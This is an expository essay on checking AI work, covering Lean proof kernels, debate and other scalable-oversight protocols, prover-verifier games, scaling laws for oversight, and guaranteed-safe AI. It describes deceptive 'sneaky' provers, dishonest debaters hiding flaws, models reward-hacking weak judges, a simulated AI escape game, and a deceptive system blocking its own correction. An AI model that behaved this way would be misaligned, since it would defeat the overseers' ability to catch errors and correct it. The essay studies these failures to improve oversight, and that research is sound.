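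Anthropic published a written walk-through of the Fermat proof along with the code. Buzzard's grant requires him to build a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will do that part of his job.

### Studies of people formalizing with AI

Direct measurements of the human time are scarce and already old. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people with at least a basic knowledge of Lean six problems each, with proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Participants had to formalize both the statements and the proofs, working unaided on three problems and with any tools they liked on the other three. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

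Access to tools raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). It had no significant effect on time. Participants were estimated to take about 7 minutes longer with tools, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the study could easily have missed a real saving of half an hour. The participant who relied most on AI had limited experience of both Lean and mathematics and solved only one of six problems.

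Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about how they wanted to work, two thirds wanted to keep creative or strategic control while using AI, and four never wanted to use it. The survey and the experiment both came before agents that write and test code by themselves were in common use, so they are better evidence about what people want to keep doing than about how long formalization takes now.

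Recent experience suggests that the time needed to formalize a proof has fallen sharply. Taylor reports that he and a colleague formalized two of their joint papers in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026, when the process was still difficult and the code very poor. Another collaborator had no experience of Lean before March and has since produced several million lines. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, and that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir". These reports come from enthusiasts with access to the best models, and nobody timed the work against a comparison group.

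### Which costs fall

Better AI reduces the work that grows with the length of a proof much more than the work that grows with the number of claims.

| Cost | What it grows with | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generating proposals | Number of attempts | Falls, as fewer attempts fail |
| Formalizing a proof | Length of the proof and gaps in the library | Fell from years to days for Fermat's Last Theorem |
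| Checking a formal proof | Length of the code | Already small: minutes for the Riemann proof with the fastest checkers |
| Tidying the code | Length of the code | Falling quickly |
| Reading statements and definitions | Number of claims and new definitions | Falls only as far as people trust machines to do the reading |
| Explaining results | Number of results that people want to understand | Drafting gets cheaper, but someone still has to follow the draft |
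| Choosing questions | Number of projects | Little change |

AI systems can help people read statements by flagging suspicious conditions for them to check. But if the models flag nothing, a person must either read the statement or trust the models, and the reason for using a kernel was to avoid that trust.

The backlog condition therefore still applies, with a smaller h. Specialists with 200 hours a month who could check five manuscripts at 40 hours each could check 200 formal statements at an hour each, but AI systems that produced forty times as many claims would cancel that gain. An overseer could keep the queue short by asking for fewer, more useful claims, since reading 200 lemmas nobody needs takes as long as reading 200 important theorems.

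Training more readers would also help by raising H. Teaching Lean to people who already know a subject takes little time, judging by Taylor's ten hours of classes. Teaching the subject itself takes years, and better AI has not yet shortened that nearly as much.

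## The workflow compared with other ways for weak judges to check strong systems

An overseer who relies on a kernel to check a proof is a weak judge checking a strong system. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as a protocol between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak but honest verifier. Several other protocols could be used to oversee AI. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge.

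Any such protocol has two error rates. The completeness error is the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim when the prover does its best to help. The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim when the prover does its best to deceive. Soundness depends on the most convincing false argument the prover can find, not on a typical one, so a referee who catches 95 percent of ordinary mistakes may still have a soundness error close to 1.

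### The three versions as protocols

In the human-proof version, the machine sends only a claim, with no argument that could mislead people, so the soundness error is the same as in ordinary mathematics. The completeness error is high because a true claim passes only if people can find a proof. The 2021 formula for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials has passed millions of tests, but nobody has proved it for every splitting.

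In the human-reading version, the machine also sends a proof. More true claims pass, since following a proof is easier than finding one, but a proof can be too long for even willing readers to check fully, as the Kepler referees found. A more capable prover makes the check less sound, because it can write longer arguments and put the mistake where readers are least likely to look. If it can also predict their reactions, it can discard the wrong proofs they would catch and submit only one they would accept.

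In the kernel-checking version, a better prover has no such advantage. If the kernel is correct and its logic is consistent, no file can pass as a proof of a false claim that a single checkable counterexample could refute, however capable the prover. A dishonest prover could still use its skill to find a bug in the kernel or to write a formal statement that differs subtly from the claim. A true claim fails the check if nobody can write out every step of a proof, and Gödel showed that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable. Better provers reduce this completeness error, as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem did, without weakening the kernel's checks.

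### Random questions

A judge can also guard against false claims without reading a proof. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that two identical-looking marbles are red and green. The colour-blind person hides the marbles, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

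The judge never sees the colours and need not be as clever as the friend, because the friend cannot predict the coin. This kind of protocol is called an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that one prover and a judge who asks random questions can settle every problem in a very large class called PSPACE. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computation to answer, and the claim must be stated in exact mathematical terms.

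### Why debate reaches further than a written proof

Debate reaches the same class, PSPACE, without coin tosses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems and compared it with simpler kinds of supervision. The judge in the paper is an efficient algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P alone.

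The class NP contains the questions for which a correct "yes" has a certificate of manageable length that the judge can check. Examples are whether a number has a factor below a given limit and whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a million lines. Such a proof can be checked quickly, even if searching for it is hopeless. Complexity theorists write an NP question as "there is an x that makes H(q, x) true", where q is the question, x is the certificate and H is the judge. A single written proof fits this pattern because the prover sends one message, which the judge then checks.

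Some questions involve a longer chain of moves and replies. For example, White can force a win at chess if White has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until checkmate. If Black had ten possible replies at each of twenty turns, a written proof covering all of them would need 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, the opponent chooses the most damaging reply, so the judge has to follow only one line. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score.

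Each speech by the opponent therefore adds a "for every" to the questions a debate can settle. If the number of speeches can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob, her opponent, knows the first figure is right and challenges the second. Alice splits her 11 into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob challenges the 5. However she splits the number, at least one part must be wrong, since the parts have to add up to her total. After seven splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 99 is prime, which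 the judge can refute by dividing 99 by 3.

For the count of primes up to 10⁶⁰, the same debate would take about 200 rounds. The judge would still only add pairs of numbers and test one number for primality at the end. No known written certificate for such a count would be as quick to check.

A judge can read even less than this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge needs to inspect only log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about a calculation with s elementary steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, names one he claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step against its two inputs.

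All these results assume a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and rest their proposal on the untested claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could not alter the pixels, whereas a debater using ordinary language can say something false.

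### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could always tell which half contained the error, but an honest debater can't always do this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people, many on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

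Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A test like Miller's shows that it is composite without finding a factor. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and factor the number in about a thousand rounds. If he picks a side at random each time, the debate almost certainly ends with a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range and finds that Alice is right about it.

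Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has probably relied on several false subclaims without knowing which ones are false.

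Bob cannot win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long correct argument. Spot checks help little, because if one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks a thousand at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with that power. The problems that debate can settle then shrink from PSPACE to about those that a judge who may toss coins could check from a written proof.

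A kernel doesn't have this problem, because it checks every step instead of relying on an opponent to find the bad one. But somebody has to write out the whole argument first, which debate was meant to avoid.

### Two replies

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which has much the same drawback. The debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, and the judge checks only a few of them. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. The drawback is that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version in steps a person can judge is too long for the system to produce, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

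Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing everything out. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, as before, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice named the right direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was.

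Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks will usually be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his estimate there will be off by at most one point, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from both sides.

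Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Against a dishonest Alice, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers wins on average, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims. Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small.

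The stability condition separates the arguments that suit this protocol from those that suit a kernel. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. In a mathematical proof with q steps, one wrong step breaks the conclusion, so ρ = q, the largest possible value. The protocol saves work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. It is therefore weakest on the tightly linked arguments that a kernel handles best, and looks more promising for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

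Someone also has to check the proof that a protocol is sound. An earlier preprint had an error in this main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability, which three of the present authors found and fixed. The current version dates from July 2026.

### Training a prover to be easy to check

Researchers at OpenAI tried another approach, training the prover to write arguments that a weak judge can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school-level mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model to recognize correct solutions and a larger one to play two roles. They rewarded the larger model for getting the small model to accept correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. They alternated between training the small model and training the larger one over several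 rounds.

The team tested whether the solutions were also easier for people to check by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When a model was trained only for correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on, and the later solutions were largely unintelligible. After training, solutions from the helpful role were about as easy to check as before, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect, although the paper warns that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

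The method depended on the gap in size between the models. It worked when training the small model took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as training the large one. At a ten-thousandth, the method's training became unstable, possibly because a judge that weak cannot verify the solutions at all. When the models were the same size, the judge did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. The method also needed the correct answers for training, which an overseer would not have for the most important claims.

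### Measuring the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap between the overseer and the system grows. It used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. Each language model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent trying to evade oversight, in four games. In one, the overseer looked for hidden sabotage in a program, in another it judged a debate, and the other two were the party game Mafia and a simulated escape by an AI system.

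The study then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one that becomes trusted in turn. Every link must hold, so five steps with a 90 percent chance of success each would succeed together only 59 percent of the time. For an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were:

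- 51.7 percent for debate
- 13.5 percent for Mafia
- 10.0 percent for sabotaged code
- 9.4 percent for the simulated escape

Debate appears to do far better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The success rates generally fell further as the gap in ability grew. These are rough estimates, since the researchers prompted the models to deceive and used a public chatbot ranking to measure general ability. A proof-checking kernel would not show the same decline because, barring bugs, whether it accepts a false proof does not depend on the prover's rating.

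### Debate with AI judges and with people

Two studies from 2026 used AI models as judges on tasks where the researchers could check the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge. In ordinary training of this kind, the stronger model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its accuracy falls. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

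Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, against 77.3 percent for a model trained with the answer key. The gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak, since without an answer key nobody knows when to stop training. The critic was limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions.

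*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. The researchers did no training and tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, a critic raised a score that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so most of the gain came from one good objection.

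Judges performed worst in the newest test with people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. After a debate between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

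Debate therefore helped, but people were still wrong about four times in ten. Only 6.5 percent of Aletheia's Erdős answers were correct. If a judge with 57.6 percent accuracy checked claims with that success rate, and was equally reliable on true and false ones, a claim the judge accepted would be correct about 9 percent of the time. When Carro and colleagues had small groups vote and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Results with AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4, without any implanted belief, did slightly worse after a debate than before it.

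These judges were not experts and read only a few hundred words, so specialists with more time might do better. But a mathematician who spends an hour on a one-line formal statement is in a much stronger position than any of these judges, because the kernel has already checked the argument.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What the claim must look like | What the judge must do | What fails as the gap in ability grows |
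|---|---|---|---|
| Human proof | An exact statement | Find a proof | People cannot find the proofs |
| Human reading | An exact statement with a written proof | Follow every step | Readers give up or accept persuasive errors |
| Kernel checking | A formal statement with a complete formal proof | Read the statement and its definitions | People miss subtle misstatements; a prover may find a kernel bug |
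| Interactive proof | A mathematical problem with a suitable structure | Ask random questions and check the answers | Soundness holds, but the prover's calculations may be too large |
| Debate | A question with opposing answers | Judge one line of argument | The honest side cannot locate the flaw, or the judge believes the wrong side |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A claim with a full argument in steps people can judge | Check a few steps | The argument becomes too long to write out |
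| Prover–estimator debate | A claim with a stable argument | Judge one small subclaim | True claims with fragile arguments lose |
| Prover–verifier training | A type of problem with known answers for training | Read a solution | The judge becomes too weak to learn from the solutions |
| Chain of overseers | A task that each model can oversee for the next | Oversee a slightly stronger system | Failures at each link multiply |

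### A critic for the formal statement

The methods can also work together. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, because the kernel can't, and a critic could help with that. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a useful critic gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which a program fails. A critic of a Lean file could similarly name an object that fits a definition but should not. For the faulty definition of a perfect number, it could name 1. The kernel would confirm that 1 fits the definition, and the overseer would only have to decide whether 1 should count as perfect.

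A judge can check such an objection without trusting the critic, and has to examine only one concrete case instead of thousands of lines of definitions. But if the critic finds nothing, the definition may still have a flaw that neither the author nor the critic could locate, which is a smaller version of the obfuscated-arguments problem. None of the experiments above tested critics on formal statements.

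## Claims that cannot be stated as theorems

A kernel can check a claim only after somebody has written it as a formal statement, and most of what an AI system might tell an overseer will not arrive in that form. The system might report that a drug is safe for children, that a company should close a factory, or that the next version of the model is honest. Three questions determine whether the workflow can handle such a claim:

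- Can anyone state it exactly, so that people who understand the statement agree on what would make it true?
- Does a certificate exist that a person or a small program could check with far less work than it took to find the answer?
- Does the exact statement capture what people care about?

The Riemann Hypothesis has an exact statement, a written proof could certify it, and the statement covers what mathematicians want to know. "The company should close the factory" has no exact statement, because "should" depends on whose interests count. "The factory will lose money next year" is exact, but no document can certify it today, and it leaves out the effect on the people who work there.

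### A program is correct

Software is the most promising case outside mathematics, because a program is already an exact object. In February 2026 a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, from the language C to Lean. The Lean version passed the test suite, and the system then proved a theorem about it. In the form that de Moura showed in his slides, *Lean*, the theorem covers every piece of data x smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level:

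decompress(compress(x, level)) = x.

There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible files of exactly one kilobyte, so testing could not establish this. By June, a presentation from Lean included a version that lets the user choose any limit in place of one gigabyte.

People want more from a compression program than this equation guarantees. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also does not limit how long the program takes or cover compressed files made by other programs, including an attacker's.

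The library's other theorems cover more of the compression format, but their coverage also has limits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment to find those limits. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know anyone had verified the code, and told it to attack the program. Claude ran sixteen fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs, for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but Claude found two bugs elsewhere.

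One bug was in the module that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive lists the size of its contents, and the module reserved that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the module.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. Numbers on a 64-bit machine wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program could write past the end of the reserved memory. The theorem about compression is still true because it describes mathematical functions, but the program people run also depends on the runtime.

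Proving more about a program used to take too much work for most projects. The team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several language models took about 20 minutes to prove strong properties of one part of a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The part builds a table of numbered states that the decoder steps through, with several states for each common symbol. One of the properties is that for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. The official description of the format offers only three sample tables to test against. The models had to change the table-building code to make the proofs easier. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the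 standard one, and the specification did not require it to be fast.

Sometimes a slow program can serve as the specification. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, and asked an AI system for a version that manages memory differently, with a proof that both give the same results. The system wrote 70 lines, and a person needs to understand only the original three. This works well when a simple version exists, but nobody has one for tasks such as giving good medical advice.

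AI systems can also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems with almost no human labour. It produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Engineers can confirm a bug by running the software, whoever wrote the specification, but a theorem gives them much weaker grounds for trusting the autopilot if nobody has read its specification.

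### An experiment will give a certain result

A prediction about an experiment is often easy to state exactly, for example that a certain alloy will conduct electricity without resistance at −100 °C. It cannot be proved, because every argument for it rests on assumptions about the material that might be wrong. People check it by making the alloy and measuring its resistance at that temperature.

The time and effort that check requires depend more on the effect being tested than on who predicted it. Suppose an AI system claims that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 60 percent. A trial with two equal groups, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size needs about 390 patients per group. If the claimed improvement is only 5 points, the trial needs nearly 1,600 per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients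 needed. If recovery means being alive after five years, the trial takes at least five years. A better AI system could propose fewer useless drugs, but testing each one would take just as long.

Robots reduce the labour of experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robotic chemist that searched ten variables at once for a better catalyst, and A-Lab, which made dozens of inorganic compounds, although later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. An experiment is only as good a check as its measurements, and a model's opinion cannot replace them. In the evaluation of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

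The measured result may also differ from the one people want. A trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure within months, while patients care about strokes they might have in ten years.

### An AI system will not deceive its users

Some claims about an AI system are exact. For example, "no prompt of ten tokens makes the model output this password" is either true or false, because a language model computes its output from a fixed set of numbers. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ such prompts, far too many to try, and nobody knows a general way to produce a short, checkable proof of a claim like this about a large model.

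Deception is harder, because nobody has an exact statement to certify. One candidate is that the system never asserts anything it believes to be false, but someone would then have to define which calculations inside the network count as a belief. A sales assistant could also meet this condition while misleading a customer, by truthfully saying that a car passed its last inspection without adding that the inspection was four years ago. A broader candidate is that the system never causes a user to believe something false, but an honest system would violate this whenever someone misread a correct answer.

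Researchers can measure a substitute, such as how often the system lies in test conversations about subjects where they know the truth. If they find no lies in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still produce up to about 300 lies a day. The bound holds only if the system behaves the same way outside the test, and a deceptive system has a reason not to. An overseer still has to weigh informal evidence, perhaps with the help of a debate.

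Overseers can sometimes check a system's output without knowing whether the system is honest, as a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof, but somebody who asks the system for advice still needs to know.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Arguments for delegating work to AI systems often start from the observation that checking work is easier than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate as a method of oversight, has argued that the same is true in almost every field of research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important idea they could not have come up with, and a buyer can test a graphics chip without knowing how to design one.

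Christiano accepts that a defender must search all of a large program for a flaw that an attacker could hide anywhere in it. But he argues that other AI systems can do this search, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. On this view, people could delegate much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and check the results.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people get only what they know how to check. In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. An awkward keyboard, for example, feels fine in the shop and becomes uncomfortable only after long use. Because buyers do not notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason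 to remove them. He expects alignment research done by AI systems to have the same kind of flaws. In the discussion that follows, he adds that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to make delegation fail if people's survival depends on it.

Wentworth has also used the halting problem against the general claim that checking is easier than producing, since anyone can write a program that halts, but checking whether a given program halts can be hard. Christiano answered that an overseer can reject any program that does not obviously halt. Proof assistants such as Lean make this a rule by requiring the proposer to supply a proof. Wentworth worried about an adversary who looks for programs that only seem to halt. A sound kernel removes this worry for the proof, but the formal statement may still not mean what it seems to mean.

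A commenter who sides with Christiano objects that Wentworth has attacked a different claim. The commenter argues that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing, and that a refrigerator's hidden flaws are a reason not to buy it only if building a better one would be easier than finding the flaws.

The mathematical results of 2026 support parts of both positions. The Riemann Hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, and the fastest independent kernel checked the proof in about three minutes, which is a strong example for Christiano's position. But thezvi reports that OpenAI's model needed an average of three hours of computing for each solution in the October release, and a specialist would need far longer to read one of the manuscripts carefully. The same specialist might never have found the proof, so checking is still easier than producing for a person. The overseer's backlog,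 however, depends on how fast a machine produces results compared with how fast a person checks them, and the machine is now faster, except where a kernel does the checking.

OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem, correct but too weak, fits Wentworth's account, because people who did not know the subject would have accepted it.

The two sides also disagree about how useful an imperfect check is. People benefit from goods they cannot fully evaluate, and they replace the ones that disappoint them. Christiano's argument is strong if an overseer can correct mistakes about AI systems in the same way. But if one mistake lets a deceptive system prevent the correction, only the hard-to-verify property matters.

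### Proofs about AI systems in the world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to extend proof to physical consequences in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. If W is the set of worlds that the model allows and ε the tolerated risk, a typical guarantee would be that

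for every world w in W, P(the system causes an unacceptable effect in w) ≤ ε.

A warehouse robot must stop before it hits a person in its way. It travels at v metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows down by a metres per second every second, so it needs 0.1v + v²/(2a) metres to stop. At v = 2 and a = 2, that is 1.2 metres. If its sensor detects people 1.5 metres away, the robot provably stops in time. On a wet floor where a is only 1, it needs 2.2 metres and hits the person. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on a world model in which the floor is dry.

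Critics object that this failure is general. Nobody can prove that a world model matches the world, or that a specification lists every harm people would want to avoid, so the uncertainty remains in the model and the specification, where no kernel can check it. No library like Mathlib exists for the behaviour of hospitals or financial markets.

Supporters reply that the model does not have to be exact if it covers enough possibilities. The warehouse could require a proof for every value of a from 0.5 upwards. The robot would then have to move about 40 percent slower, at about 1.17 metres per second. The robot could also measure its own braking and stop work if a fell below 0.5. Engineers already design bridges with similar margins, and inspectors can test an assumption that is written down.

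The reply is convincing for machines whose relevant surroundings can be described by a few equations, though those machines lose some performance. It is much weaker for a system that advises people, because the world model would have to cover what users believe and how they react to what they read. A wide enough safety margin might rule out nearly every answer. The specification would also need an exact definition of deception, which nobody has.

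### Cheap and costly checks across the sciences

Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking research in eight tiers. Formal verifiers come first, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. The bottom tiers are human judgment, weak signals and assessments by AI models. The clearest successes come from systems such as FunSearch that have a built-in automatic check.

Most AI research agents have no such check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out some or all steps of research, most of them in computing and machine learning. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38 percent had any method for checking that a result was new, though the reviewers who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released files. Of the nine systems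 meant to test their own results and continue from them without human help, only one included an outside measurement in that process, and it predates agents based on language models.

Researchers seem to be moving towards fields where results are easy to check. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted entries on the main preprint server from January to August 2026. Mathematics had 47,127, up 33.5 percent on the same months of 2025, while the physics listings together grew by 16.5 percent and experimental nuclear physics by 2.6 percent. The mathematics count was also 11.9 percent above what they predicted from trends in other fields. They argue that the timing fits AI systems becoming good enough at work that people can verify, although the counts cannot establish the cause. More preprints do not necessarily mean more correct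 results, and they name verification as one of the main constraints on research.

When claims are easy to generate, they may do more harm in fields where they are hard to check. *LLM verification* (2025) lists the quality of an academic paper and the soundness of a human-written proof as hard to verify, and warns that machine-written text can damage communication where checking is hard. For example, a journal that receives ten times as many plausible medical papers cannot run ten times as many trials to check them.

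Alignment research includes some claims that are quick to check and others that are not. Proofs of theorems about oversight protocols are quick to check, and a kernel would have rejected the flawed proof in the first version of prover–estimator debate. One commenter on Wentworth's essay suggests that people who require proofs could therefore delegate theoretical alignment work more safely than experiments. A claim that a system has a particular flaw is also quick to check, by running the system on an input that triggers the flaw. No quick test can show whether a training method that works on today's models will keep working on more capable ones, or whether a definition of honesty is the right one.

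The search for flaws in the checkers themselves has already produced a result that is easy to verify. De Moura calls the soundness of Lean's kernel AI safety infrastructure, and programs verified in Lean also depend on Lean's runtime. Claude needed 19 hours of fuzzing to find the overflow in the runtime, but anyone can confirm it with a five-line program, without trusting Claude. That program cannot show that the runtime has no other flaws.
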